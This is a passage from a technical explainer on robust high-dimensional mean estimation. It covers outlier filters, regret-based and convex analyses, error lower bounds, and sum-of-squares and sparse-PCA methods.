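The proof that outliers lose more weight than inliers in each round assumes that the filter has so far removed at most 2ε of the weight. The outliers started with at most ε, so the inliers have lost at most ε and the total loss stays below 2ε. The proof therefore applies again in the next round. The process must end, because outliers with no weight left cannot account for half of the score. When it ends, the certificate gives an error of order √ε.

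Random removal takes out more outliers than inliers only on average, so a particular run may remove too many inliers. To bound this risk, Diakonikolas and Kane track the number of inliers missing from the data plus the number of outliers still in it. This total starts at 2εn, since the adversary has replaced εn inliers with outliers. Removing an inlier raises it by 1 and removing an outlier lowers it by 1, so its expected value never increases. The probability that a non-negative quantity with this property ever reaches three times its starting value is at most 1/3. Therefore, with probability at least 2/3, no more than 6εn inliers are ever missing, and if the clean data are (6ε, δ)-stable, the certificate lemma applies to the result.

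A filter that removed only points certain to be outliers would do worse. Diakonikolas and Kane attribute the logarithmic growth in the errors of Klivans, Long and Servedio's 2009 method to its use of this rule.

### The example to the end

The point where a random-removal filter should stop is easiest to see when the filter removes one point at a time and recomputes the scores after each removal. The table follows the 100-dimensional example, assuming that the remaining inliers still have a variance of 1 along v.

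| Outliers in the data | Top eigenvalue | Outliers' share of the score | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.70 | 79% | 0.50 |
| 3% | 3.88 | 73% | 0.30 |
| 2% | 2.94 | 65% | 0.20 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 50% | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 2, the filter stops when about 1 per cent of the data are outliers and the mean is off by about 0.10. At that stage, the next point removed would be as likely to be an inlier as an outlier. The inliers contribute about 1 to the average score throughout, so when the average falls to about 2, the outliers contribute only about half of it.

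Out of every 1,000 points, the filter removes about 40 outliers and 17 inliers. The number that Diakonikolas and Kane track falls from 100 to about 77, well below the 300 their proof allows. If the filter scored only the most extreme 5 per cent of the points, outliers would still account for about 80 per cent of the total score when they made up 1 per cent of the data, so the filter could safely continue.

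### How many rounds a filter needs

Soft down-weighting removes at least one point per round, and the University of Washington notes bound the number of rounds by 2εn + 1. For 10,000 points and ε = 0.05, the bound is 1,001 rounds. The method is slow when one extremely distant point has such a high score that all the others lose almost no weight.

Pruning by distance prevents this. If every remaining point is within order √(d/ε) of the centre, no score exceeds order d/ε, and each round removes at least order ε/d of the weight. The total loss can't exceed 2ε, so the filter stops after at most order d rounds. With the power method for finding the eigenvector, the whole computation takes order nd² operations, up to logarithmic factors.

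University of Washington's *Lecture 14* (2025) gives an example in which the basic filter needs d rounds. The adversary places outliers in both directions along each of the d coordinate axes, at equal distances from the center, and farther out on each successive axis. The mean doesn't move, but the variance along axis i is about 1 + 100i². The top eigenvector is the last axis, and the outliers on the other axes have zero projection onto it, so each round clears only one axis. Pruning by distance would also catch the outliers here, but according to the Lecture 5 notes, some polynomial dependence on d is unavoidable for the basic filter even after preprocessing. Nearly linear-time variants avoid this dependence by scoring points along many directions at once.

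### Filtering as an optimisation problem

The goal of filtering can also be stated without a removal rule, as finding the weights that minimise the top eigenvalue of the weighted covariance. As before, the weights add up to 1 and have an upper limit, here 1/(n − k), where k is somewhat larger than the number of outliers. Every allowed weighting is an average of equal weightings on n − k points. A small increase in the weight of point i changes the variance along v in proportion to the point's score, apart from a constant that is the same for all points. Down-weighting high-scoring points is therefore a descent step for this minimisation.

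The problem is not convex, so a descent method might end at a poor local minimum. Consider one-dimensional data with a quarter of the points at −3, half at 0 and a quarter at 3, and let k = n/4. Dropping either the left or the right group gives a variance of 2. The average of those two weightings has a variance of 3, whereas in a convex problem it could not exceed 2. Convexity fails because the mean changes with the weights.

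Two results from 2020, both described by Oliveira and colleagues, show that the local minima are harmless when ε is small. Cheng, Diakonikolas, Ge and Soltanolkotabi proved that any approximately stationary point, where no small change of the weights lowers the eigenvalue much, gives an accurate estimate of the mean. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt simplified the analysis and showed that such points are approximate global minima if ε < 1/3. For ε ≥ 1/3, stationary points can be arbitrarily far from optimal.

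A dataset with all the inliers at one location and all the outliers at another, a distance R away, shows why the limit is 1/3. With k = εn, the caps limit the outliers' total weight to ε/(1 − ε). If ε < 1/3, this is less than half, so the weighted mean is always closer to the inliers and the outliers have the higher scores. At ε = 1/3, the outliers can have exactly half the weight. The mean is then midway between the clusters and every point has the same score, so the scores give no basis for choosing which cluster to down-weight. For a larger ε, the outliers can have more than half the weight, which gives the inliers the higher scores. Down-weighting the inliers then leaves the mean nearer the outliers, with an error of more than R/2.

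### A proof by regret minimisation

Earlier proofs that filters work tracked progress with quantities constructed by hand. Hopkins and colleagues replaced these quantities with a standard result from online learning. In that setting, a learner spreads weight over n experts, observes a loss for each expert in every round, and shifts weight away from those with high losses. The multiplicative weights method does this by multiplying each expert's weight by a factor that decreases with its loss. The method is known to have small regret, which is the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed weighting in hindsight.

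Here the experts are the data points and the losses are the scores. The learner's loss in a round is the weighted average score, which is the top eigenvalue L. One fixed weighting to compare it with is equal weight on the surviving inliers. If γ is the step size, ρ is the largest score and T is the number of rounds, the standard bound gives

average L ≤ (1 + γ) × (average score of the inliers) + ρ log(1/(1 − ε)) / (γT)

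The average score of the inliers is again their variance plus a term of order εL. After pruning, ρ is at most of order d/ε, and log(1/(1 − ε)) is about ε, so the last term is of order d/T for a fixed γ. After order d rounds, the average eigenvalue is therefore at most a constant, so at least one round has an eigenvalue no larger than that constant.

The theorem that Hopkins and colleagues prove in this way makes no assumption about the data's distribution. Suppose ε ≤ 1/10 and some weights of at most 1/((1 − ε)n) and some centre give a top eigenvalue of at most λ. Their filter then finds weights of at most 1/((1 − 3ε)n) and a centre that give a top eigenvalue of at most 60λ, in O(d) rounds. The certificate depends on the square root of the eigenvalue, so the factor of 60 increases the error bound by a factor of at most about 8. They also show that solving this problem is enough to estimate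 the mean of heavy-tailed data, which contain large values even without an adversary.

The same argument applies to ordinary gradient descent on the weights. For robust mean estimation, Cheng and colleagues had proved a bound on the order of n²d⁴ steps, and this argument lowers it to the order of nd². With n = 10,000 and d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls from 10¹⁶ steps to 10⁸, but the filter's own bound is on the order of 100.

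Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt independently gave a regret analysis at about the same time. Hopkins and colleagues consider their proof simpler, but acknowledge that the Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt framework extends to linear regression and covariance estimation, while their own may not.

### A hidden convex problem

Oliveira and colleagues explain the good behaviour of the non-convex problem by comparing it with a convex one that no algorithm can observe. For weights w, they measure the spread of the data around the true mean μ instead of the weighted mean. Let Σ_w(μ) be the weighted second-moment matrix around μ, and let Σ be the true covariance of the inliers. The hidden objective is

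F(w) = top eigenvalue of (Σ_w(μ) − Σ)

Σ_w(μ) is linear in the weights because μ is fixed, so F is convex. In practice μ and Σ are unknown, so an algorithm uses the weighted mean in place of μ and some matrix Σ̂₀, possibly zero, in place of Σ. The resulting scores are an inexact gradient of F.

Let D be the distance between the current weighted mean and the weighted mean at the minimum of F. Apart from sampling error and the error in the stand-in, using these scores instead of the true gradient loses at most 2D². By the certificate lemma, F exceeds its minimum by at least about ((1 − κ)/κ)D², where κ = k/n is the share of points trimmed. Steps along the scores make progress when this excess is larger than the loss, that is, when (1 − κ)/κ > 2, or κ < 1/3. At κ = 0.05, the ratio (1 − κ)/κ is 19. The limit of 1/3 agrees with Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt's, and Oliveira and colleagues also observed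 it in numerical experiments.

The analysis covers four methods that differ in how they turn scores into new weights. All of them start from equal weights, compute one top eigenvector per step, and return to the capped weights after each update. The final estimate uses an average of the weights over many steps. The error from stopping after T steps shrinks at the rates below.

| Method | Update of the weights | Error in the mean | Excess of F over its minimum |
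|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge (entropic mirror descent) | multiply by an exponential that decreases with the score | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/2) |
| Projected subgradient | subtract a multiple of the score | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/2) |
| Multiplicative weights | multiply by 1 minus a multiple of the score | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/2) |
| Mean-induced mirror descent | limit each step mainly by how far it moves the weighted mean | T^(−1/2) | T^(−1) |

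Halving the error in the mean takes 16 times as many steps with the first three methods and 4 times as many with the mean-induced method. The mean-induced method is also the only one with a guarantee for its final weights as well as for an average. But each of its steps requires solving a quadratic program in n variables, and its bound has a much larger constant. Ignoring absolute constants, the bound is better than Hedge's only after (1 + √k M/ν₂)⁴ steps, where M is the length of the longest data vector and ν₂ is the largest standard deviation of the inliers in any direction. For k = 556, M = 10 and ν₂ = 1, that is about 3 billion steps. These are worst-case bounds and the method may do better in practice, but they give little reason to choose it for a problem of this size.

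The long-run error of all four methods depends on how heavy the inliers' tails are. Let ν_p be the p-th root of the inliers' largest p-th moment around μ in any direction. Corruption adds a term of order ν_p ε^(1−1/p) to the usual sampling error, for whichever p ≥ 2 makes that term smallest. At ε = 0.01, the factor ε^(1−1/p) is 0.1 for p = 2 and about 0.03 for p = 4.

Earlier reweighting methods typically needed p and ν_p in advance, for instance to set a stopping threshold. Here, the user supplies only ε, an acceptable probability of failure and the number of steps. The first two determine k, which is 556 for 10,000 points, ε = 0.05, a failure probability of 1 per cent and a margin of 10 per cent over the number of outliers. The step sizes for Hedge and the projected subgradient method follow from k, the number of steps and the length of the longest data vector. The mean-induced method is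 a partial exception, because tuning it requires ν₂.

The methods reach this error only if the covariance of the inliers is known or is an unknown multiple of the identity. For a general unknown covariance, the bound has an extra term of order √(ε‖Σ‖), and lighter tails no longer improve the overall rate. An approximate eigenvector is enough in every case, though the methods then tolerate slightly less corruption. If the variance along the computed direction is within 10 per cent of the maximum, the limit on κ falls from 0.333 to about 0.321.

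## Why does the error scale with the square root of ε, and when is it smaller?

If we assume only that the inliers have bounded covariance, a filter has an error of order √ε, or about 0.1 when 1 per cent of the data are corrupted. The square root comes from this assumption, not from filtering. If we know only that the variance is at most 1, no estimator has a better error rate, even in one dimension with unlimited data and computing time. Stronger assumptions allow smaller errors, but fast algorithms cannot always achieve them.

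### A lower bound from a rare value

Under a one-dimensional distribution P, every sample equals 0. Under another, Q, a sample equals 1/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The mean of Q is ε × 1/√ε = √ε, and its variance is ε × (1/√ε)² − (√ε)² = 1 − ε, so both distributions have variance below 1. With ε = 0.01, about one sample in a hundred from Q equals 10, and the mean of Q is 0.1.

Suppose the clean data come from Q. About εn of the points equal 1/√ε, and a strong adversary can replace them all with zeros. (Making the rare value slightly rarer keeps the number of replacements within the budget and hardly changes the mean.) The estimator then receives only zeros, as it would from untouched samples of P, so it must give the same answer in both cases. Since the true means differ by √ε, its error is at least √ε/2 in one of them.

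In Huber's model, the adversary can start from P and add contamination at the value 1/√ε, without needing to delete anything. The mixture is then identical to Q, so nobody can tell whether the large values are outliers or rare inliers.

Diakonikolas and Kane state the general principle that if two permitted distributions differ by at most ε in total variation, an adversary can make them indistinguishable. Their means can still be far apart, even if the distributions differ only in the tails. A fraction ε of the inliers at distance R contributes εR to the mean. Without any assumptions, R, and therefore the error, can be arbitrarily large. The variance bound requires εR² to be at most about 1, so R is at most about 1/√ε and the contribution is at most about √ε.

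### The matching upper bound

The certificate for bounded covariance shows that a filter reaches this rate. Take the soft down-weighting filter that stops when the top eigenvalue is at most 11, and suppose the clean points have variance at most 2. When the filter stops, it has removed at most 2ε of the weight, so the distance between its output and the mean of the clean points is at most

(2√(2ε) + √(2ε × 11)) / (1 − 2ε) ≈ 7.5√ε / (1 − 2ε)

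For ε = 0.01 this is 0.77. The lower bound was 0.05, so the constants leave much room for improvement, but both bounds shrink at the same rate as ε decreases. If the inliers' variance is at most σ² instead of a fixed constant, both bounds scale with σ.

### How lighter tails reduce the error

The possible error is smaller under any assumption that keeps a share ε of the inliers closer to the mean. If the p-th moment is at most 1, then εRᵖ is at most about 1, so R is at most about ε^(−1/p) and the error is at most about ε^(1−1/p). For a subgaussian distribution, whose tails in every direction fall at least as fast as those of a Gaussian, R is at most of order √log(1/ε). The table leaves out constants, so its last column shows only relative sizes.

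| Assumption about the inliers | Distance at which a share ε can lie | Best possible error | Error at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded covariance | ε^(−1/2) | √ε | 0.1 |
| Bounded p-th moment (here p = 4) | ε^(−1/p) | ε^(1−1/p) | 0.032 |
| Subgaussian, identity covariance | √log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 |
| Gaussian, identity covariance | √log(1/ε) | ε | 0.01 |

The errors in the last two rows differ even though the tails are the same, because a subgaussian distribution can be asymmetric. Reflecting the top 1 per cent of a standard Gaussian's values to the negative side lowers the mean to −0.053 but leaves the second moment at 1 and the tails light. An adversary who can corrupt 1 per cent of the data can undo the reflection, making the data look like a standard Gaussian with mean 0. Any estimator gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be off by at least 0.027 in one of them.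 If the inliers are known to be Gaussian, the asymmetric distribution is ruled out, and the median estimates the mean to within order ε.

Some error is unavoidable even for Gaussian data. Two Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0.025 apart have nearly the same density. In Huber's model, an adversary can mix 1 per cent of noise into each, placed where the other is denser, and make the two mixtures identical. Any estimator must then have an error of at least about 0.0125, half the distance between the means, for one of the two Gaussians, however large the sample.

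These rates can be achieved in every dimension if computing time doesn't matter. Diakonikolas and Kane's grid method achieves them in exponential time. It uses the median in each direction for Gaussian data and a trimmed mean for the other classes. A trimmed mean discards the most extreme values at both ends.

### Lowering the threshold when the covariance is known

The constant-threshold filter's error rate is no better on Gaussian data. The University of Washington's *Lecture 7* (2025) notes that the √ε analysis of this filter is tight. In the 100-dimensional example, a threshold of 2 left in outliers that made up 1 per cent of the data and lay 10 units from μ, which caused an error of 0.1.

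If 1 per cent of the points are outliers, all in a single spot, a variance threshold of 1.08 would limit their distance from μ to about 3 units and the error to about 0.03. But the filter can't simply keep removing points by score until the variance is that low. With the outliers at distance 3, the inliers account for about 92 per cent of the total score, so removing points at random in proportion to their scores would take out about 11 inliers for every outlier.

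As in the earlier filter for inliers with variance close to 1, the solution is to score only the most extreme points. In this example, the top 2 per cent consists of the outliers, with scores of about 8.8, and an equal number of inliers, with an average score of about 8.4, so the outliers now account for slightly more than half of the score. Their share would be larger if they were farther out, and the filter would have to stop if they were much closer. The lowest safe threshold is therefore near 1.08.

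For general ε, the largest ε fraction of squared Gaussian values has an average of order log(1/ε), so those inliers contribute order ε log(1/ε) to the variance. The threshold must exceed 1 by at least that much. The Lecture 7 filter stops when the covariance differs from the identity by at most a constant times ε log(1/ε) in every direction. Otherwise it down-weights points whose scores are in the top 2ε fraction. The proof that outliers lose more weight than inliers compares four totals. Let E be the amount by which the top eigenvalue exceeds 1, and suppose E is a large multiple of ε log(1/ε).

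1. The scores of all the points add up to 1 + E. The inliers account for at most 1 plus terms of order ε log(1/ε) and εE, which are small compared with E. The outliers therefore hold a total score of order E.
2. The outliers have at most ε of the weight, so at least half of the weight in the top 2ε share belongs to inliers. Goodness, a condition on Gaussian samples closely related to stability, limits the total score of these inliers to order ε log(1/ε) + ε²E.
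3. Their average score is therefore at most of order log(1/ε) + εE. Every point outside the top group scores no more than this, and the outliers there add at most order ε log(1/ε) + ε²E.
4. Nearly all of the outliers' total of order E must then lie inside the top group, where it exceeds the inliers' total.

The certificate lemma bounds the final error by a constant times δ + √(ελ), where λ is the excess variance at which the filter stops. For Gaussian data, δ is of order ε√log(1/ε) and λ is of order ε log(1/ε), so both terms are of order ε√log(1/ε).

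The tail-cutting filter reaches the same rate. Outliers that stay within the expected Gaussian tail at every distance can add at most order ε log(1/ε) to the variance. If the excess variance is larger than that, the tail must be heavier than expected at some distance, and the filter can cut there.

If the inliers are Gaussian with a known covariance Σ other than the identity, multiplying every point by Σ^(−1/2) reduces the problem to the identity-covariance case. If the inliers have identity covariance and bounded p-th moments but not Gaussian tails, the stability-based filter has an error of order ε^(1−1/p), which also matches the table.

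Under strong contamination, ε√log(1/ε) may be the best error a fast algorithm can achieve for Gaussian data, although order ε is possible in principle. The evidence is a lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which use data only through approximate averages. Diakonikolas and Kane report that any such algorithm needs more than polynomial time to improve on ε√log(1/ε).

### Order ε under Huber contamination

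In Huber's model, where the adversary cannot delete inliers, a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve error of order ε. Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart found the first such algorithm in 2018. The filters described so far don't achieve this error even against this weaker adversary. They check one direction at a time and stop when the variance is 1 plus order ε log(1/ε), so outliers at a distance of order √log(1/ε) can remain.

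The 2018 algorithm examines several perpendicular directions together, because an inlier is often far out in one direction but rarely in many at once. About 1 per cent of Gaussian inliers have a squared distance from the mean above 6.6 along a given direction. Summed over 5 perpendicular directions, the squared distance exceeds 15.1 for the same share of inliers, or 3.0 per direction. Over 20 directions the figure is 37.6, or 1.9 per direction. Outliers that raise the variance in many directions therefore stand out at much smaller distances in each direction. About log(1/ε) directions are enough to replace the factor log(1/ε) in the threshold with a constant.

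The algorithm then works as follows:

1. While the r-th largest eigenvalue exceeds 1 by more than a constant times ε, with r of order log(1/ε), project the points onto the top r eigenvectors and filter those that lie too far from the mean.
2. When this stops, fewer than r directions still have too much variance. In all the perpendicular directions, the excess is of order ε, so the certificate gives the sample mean an error of order ε.
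3. In the few remaining directions, estimate the mean by brute force, using medians along a grid of directions. This takes time exponential in r, which is only polynomial in 1/ε.
4. Add the two parts of the estimate.

The certificate lemma's other term, δ, must also be of order ε. The only missing inliers are those the filter removed, so it must remove fewer inliers than before. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) uses a filter that removes at least about log(1/ε) outliers for every inlier. The filter therefore removes at most a fraction ε/log(1/ε) of the inliers, which moves their mean by less than order ε.

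Their paper also reduces the computing time from order nd² to order nd plus roughly 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors and a slightly higher power of 1/ε. The older algorithm can be slow because the adversary can predict its directions and hide outliers perpendicular to them. The newer one picks random directions of large variance. If a few eigenvectors dominate, the random directions nearly coincide, so the algorithm sets one of those eigenvectors aside and continues in the perpendicular directions.

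Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination*, extend the result to k-sparse means. Their polynomial-time algorithm achieves an error of order ε with about k² log d/ε² samples, up to factors of log(1/ε). Earlier efficient algorithms for sparse means had errors of order ε√log(1/ε). Sparse filters score points with matrices instead of single directions, so there is no obvious way to divide the space into a few bad directions and many good ones. The 2024 algorithm divides the coordinates instead. It repeatedly finds a small group of coordinates with excess variance and sets it aside. If it finds about log(1/ε) such groups, it filters the points using all of them together. Otherwise, the sample mean is accurate on the remaining coordinates, and the non-sparse algorithm uses fresh samples to estimate the mean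 on the roughly k² coordinates set aside.

The improvement is a factor of √log(1/ε), which is 2.1 at ε = 0.01 and 3.0 at ε = 0.0001. At these levels of corruption, the hidden constants may matter as much as the better rate. The improvement also requires the data to be Gaussian or to come from one of some similar symmetric distributions, because the lopsided example rules out an error of order ε for subgaussian data in general.

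### Unknown covariance

If the inliers' covariance is unknown, a filter has no baseline for measuring excess variance, so outliers can go undetected in a direction where the inliers vary little. In the earlier example, the Gaussian inliers had variance 0 along v, and outliers making up 1 per cent of the sample shifted the mean by 0.1 while the sample covariance still looked like the identity.

When the covariance is general and unknown, light tails do not help a filter. Oliveira and colleagues report an extra error term of order √(ε‖Σ‖) for this case, and filtering and reweighting methods still had it in 2026. At ε = 0.01 and a largest inlier variance of ‖Σ‖ = 1, √(ε‖Σ‖) is 0.1 whether the inliers have only two bounded moments or are exactly Gaussian. For Gaussian data, an exponential-time method could achieve an error of order ε using a number of samples that grows only linearly with d.

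The missing baseline seems to be a problem for fast algorithms in general. According to Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues' 2023 paper, two broad types of polynomial-time algorithm need on the order of d² samples, up to logarithmic factors, to get an error well below √ε for a Gaussian with unknown covariance. These are statistical query algorithms and low-degree tests, which decide by evaluating a low-degree polynomial in the data. In 1,000 dimensions, d² is a million samples, whereas the exponential-time method needs a constant multiple of 1,000. In the example above, the corrupted data have the same mean and covariance as a clean Gaussian, so an algorithm has to examine higher moments to detect the corruption.

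*How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* also gives evidence of hardness for distributions that need not be Gaussian, based on the small-set expansion hypothesis. Besides its result on resilience, the paper gives a direct reduction to robust mean estimation, but from a nonstandard variant of the small-set expansion problem. None of these results proves that a fast algorithm is impossible, because the lower bounds cover only restricted types of algorithm and the reductions depend on unproven conjectures.

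### Estimating a Gaussian covariance first

For Gaussian data, an algorithm with about d² samples can avoid the problem by estimating the covariance robustly, rescaling the data so that the covariance is close to the identity, and then running the lower-threshold filter.

The covariance Σ is also a mean, because if x and y are independent inliers, the matrix (x − y)(x − y)ᵀ/2 has mean Σ, whatever the value of μ. A filter can therefore treat each such matrix as one long vector and look for directions in which these vectors vary too much. This again requires a baseline for how much they should vary. For a Gaussian, the covariance determines all the higher moments, including this expected spread, so an algorithm can improve its estimate of Σ and its baseline together. The problem is much larger than estimating the mean, because a covariance matrix has about d²/2 distinct entries, or 500,000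 for d = 1,000.

The estimate of Σ doesn't have to be perfect. In Oliveira and colleagues' analysis, an estimated covariance adds an error of order √(ετ), where τ is its largest overestimate of the variance in any direction plus its largest underestimate. At ε = 0.01, τ = 0.05 adds about 0.022, which is close to the ε√log(1/ε) rate for known covariance. The first polynomial-time estimators of 2016 already achieved this rate for Gaussians with unknown covariance, according to the 2023 paper. For other distributions, Σ doesn't determine the higher moments, so this approach has no baseline for them.

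### Sum-of-squares methods

Sum-of-squares methods replace the variance test with a test of higher moments. If a set of inliers has p-th moments at most Bᵖ in every direction, then any share ε of the points can move its mean by at most order B ε^(1−1/p), whatever the covariance is. Searching for a large subset of the data with small p-th moments would therefore give a good estimate, as the exhaustive search for a resilient subset does.

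However, the largest p-th moment over all directions is hard to compute for p ≥ 4, whereas the largest variance is just an eigenvalue. Sum-of-squares methods therefore require the moment bound to have an algebraic proof of a particular form. A distribution has certifiably bounded p-th moments, for an even p, if

Bᵖ‖v‖ᵖ − E[(v·(X − μ))ᵖ]

can be written as a sum of squares of polynomials in the coordinates of v. A sum of squares is never negative, so this proves the bound for every v at once. For example, let X have two independent coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The fourth moment along v = (a, b) is a⁴ + 6a²b² + b⁴. Subtracting this from 3(a² + b²)² leaves 2a⁴ + 2b⁴, which is a sum of squares and proves that the fourth moment is at most 3 for every unit vector.

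A semidefinite program can search for such proofs. It can also replace the exponential search over subsets, and the error bound also holds for its solution because each step of the argument has a sum-of-squares proof. Work from 2017 and 2018 used this approach to achieve errors of order ε^(1−1/p) when the covariance is unknown.

For several years, researchers could verify the condition only for special families, such as subgaussian distributions with independent coordinates or rotational symmetry. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) proves that every subgaussian distribution satisfies it for every even p. This improves the best polynomial-time guarantee for a general subgaussian distribution from √ε to ε^(1−1/p) for any fixed p. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the error bound drops from 0.1 to 0.032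 with p = 4 and to 0.018 with p = 8.

Many specialists had expected the opposite, partly because of the small-set expansion hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, then for any fixed order, some distributions have moments as small as a Gaussian's up to that order but no useful certificate even for the fourth moment. The new theorem is consistent with this because a subgaussian distribution has bounded moments of every order.

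The number of samples needed is polynomial in dᵖ, so it grows quickly with p. For d = 100 and p = 4, dᵖ is already 10⁸. Some growth of this kind may be unavoidable. The 2024 paper cites lower bounds suggesting that, even for simple subgaussian distributions, efficient algorithms need a number of samples equal to d raised to a power proportional to p to achieve an error of ε^(1−1/p).

Sum-of-squares methods also work when outliers make up almost half of the data. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) obtains the optimal error of order √log(1/(1 − 2ε)) for subgaussian data, in slightly more than polynomial time. This expression is about 2 at ε = 0.49 and grows without limit as ε approaches 1/2, where the adversary can plant a complete copy of the distribution elsewhere.

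The lower bound of d² samples for errors below √ε assumes that ε stays fixed as d grows, so fewer samples may be enough when ε is small. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for Gaussians with unknown covariance that needs roughly ε²d² + d samples, up to small extra powers of d and 1/ε. For ε = 0.05 and d = 10,000, that is about 260,000 samples before the extra powers, compared with d² = 100 million. The error is of order √‖Σ‖ times a power of ε slightly above 1/2, so the gain over a filter is modest. The running time is n raised to a power inversely proportional to the extra exponent, so reducing the extra powers of d makes the algorithm slower.

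The same paper considers a stricter measure of error, ‖Σ^(−1/2)(μ̂ − μ)‖, which measures the error in each direction relative to the inliers' spread there. A filter's bound of √(ε‖Σ‖) constrains this measure only weakly if the variance is large in one direction and tiny in another. The paper achieves order √ε with a similar number of samples, and proves that statistical query algorithms and low-degree tests need about ε²d² samples, up to logarithmic factors.

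## How does sparse PCA let a filter work with fewer samples than dimensions?

The filters described so far need more samples than dimensions. With fewer, even clean data have a large variance in some directions, so a filter that searches every direction removes good points. If the mean is sparse, the filter only has to check sparse directions, where clean data still have a variance close to 1. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Sparse PCA limits this search to k-sparse directions, those with at most k nonzero coordinates. Sparse PCA is hard to solve exactly, so sparse filters use substitutes that are easier to compute.

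### Clean data when n is below d

With 1,000 clean samples from a standard Gaussian in 100,000 dimensions, a typical sample lies √d ≈ 316 from μ. Along the line from μ to that sample, it contributes 316²/1,000 = 100 to the variance, while all the other samples together contribute about 1. Every inlier therefore seems to cause excess variance in its own direction. The top eigenvalue is even higher, about (1 + √(d/n))² = 121.

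Deleting inliers cannot bring the top eigenvalue down to the filter's threshold of 11, because each deletion lowers n and raises the eigenvalue further. The filter is also unlikely to find real outliers. If the adversary places 5 per cent of the points at μ + 10v, the variance along v is still about 5.70, as it was in 100 dimensions, but the accidental variance in other directions is now 121.

The sample mean is useless here even without an adversary, since its error is about √(d/n) = 10. Each coordinate is off by only about 0.03, but these errors accumulate over 100,000 coordinates. If μ is known to be sparse, an estimator can remove nearly all of them by setting most coordinates to zero.

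### Why sparse directions are enough

If μ and its estimate both have at most k non-zero coordinates, their difference has at most 2k. The error then lies along a 2k-sparse direction, so an algorithm that bounds the error in every such direction also bounds the Euclidean error.

To make an estimate sparse, the algorithm keeps its k largest coordinates and sets the others to zero. Iakovidis and Pensia (2026) show in *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* that if the original estimate is within δ of a k-sparse μ along every k-sparse direction, the sparse estimate is within √6 δ ≈ 2.45δ of μ in Euclidean distance. If μ is only approximately sparse, the bound grows by about 3.45 times the length of the part of μ outside its k largest coordinates.

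Liu, Shen and colleagues (2018) prove in *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression* that a shifted mean also implies excess variance when the search is restricted to sparse directions. Suppose outliers make up at most a 2ε fraction of the data and the error of the mean on its worst k coordinates is Δ, well above the sampling noise. Then some k-sparse direction has an excess variance of at least Δ²/(4ε). Apart from the constant, this matches the δ²/ε in the ordinary certificate.

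In the example, let μ have two non-zero coordinates and let v = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, …, 0)/2, so the filter has to check 4-sparse directions. The variance of the 1,000 clean samples stays below about 2 in every such direction, so the variance of 5.70 along v stands out.

### Sparse PCA and its relaxation

Checking every sparse direction takes too long, because there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 4 coordinates out of 100,000, and each choice requires its own eigenvector computation. An efficient algorithm that works for every matrix is unlikely to exist. Iakovidis and Pensia note that even approximating the largest k-sparse variance to within some fixed percentage is NP-hard in the worst case, and that there is evidence of hardness for random Gaussian data too.

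The usual substitute is a semidefinite program. It replaces the vector v with a d × d matrix H and solves

maximise Tr(Σ̂H) subject to H ⪰ 0, Tr(H) = 1 and Σ |Hᵢⱼ| ≤ k

Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. H ⪰ 0 means that H is positive semidefinite, so uᵀHu is nonnegative for any vector u. The last condition limits the entrywise ℓ1 norm of H, the sum of the absolute values of all its entries.

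Every k-sparse unit vector v corresponds to an allowed matrix, H = vvᵀ:

1. For any u, uᵀvvᵀu = (u·v)², which is never negative.
2. The trace of vvᵀ is the sum of the vᵢ², which is 1.
3. The absolute entries of vvᵀ add up to (Σ|vᵢ|)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most k for a unit vector with k non-zero coordinates.
4. The objective Tr(Σ̂vvᵀ) equals vᵀΣ̂v, the variance along v.

The allowed matrices therefore include one for every k-sparse direction, along with many that correspond to no single direction. The program's optimum is at least the largest k-sparse variance, so if the optimum is small, the variance is small in every k-sparse direction. Because the allowed matrices form a convex set and the objective is linear in H, a computer can solve the program in polynomial time.

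The limit on the entries of H keeps accidental variance in dense directions from inflating the optimum. With k = 1, the diagonal of H already reaches the limit, so H must be diagonal and the optimum is the largest variance of a single coordinate. With k = d, the limit has no effect and the optimum is the ordinary top eigenvalue. For values in between, Σ̂ can be written as I plus an error matrix. The identity contributes exactly 1 to the objective, and the error matrix contributes at most k times its largest entry. This factor of k is why the relaxation needs on the order of k² log d samples. In the example, the largest of the error matrix's 10 billion entries is about 0.2, so with a limit of 4 the optimum for clean data is at most about 1.8, compared with a top eigenvalue of 121. After corruption, the optimum is at least 5.70, the value given by H = vvᵀ.

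The relaxation bounds variance only from above. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two equally weighted points, (2.5, 0) and (0, 0), whose variance is 1.5625 in the first coordinate and 0 in the second. Subtracting the identity leaves 0.5625 and −1. For k = 1 the relaxation returns 0.5625, although the variance in the second coordinate is further from 1. Liu and colleagues also repaired an earlier proof, for an ellipsoid algorithm built on the same relaxation, that didn't account for this. A filter isn't affected, because it tests only for excess variance.

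### A filter built on the relaxation

Liu and colleagues designed their filter to estimate average gradients in sparse regression, but it also estimates sparse means. One round works as follows, with k now standing for the sparsity of the directions to be checked:

1. Average the current points, keep the 2k largest coordinates of the average, and set the rest to zero. Call the result m.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ̂ of the points, measuring deviations from m instead of from the plain average.
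3. Solve the relaxation for Σ̂. Let λ* be its optimum and H* the matrix that attains it.
4. If λ* is below a threshold, stop and output m.
5. Otherwise, give each point x the score τ = (x − m)ᵀH*(x − m).
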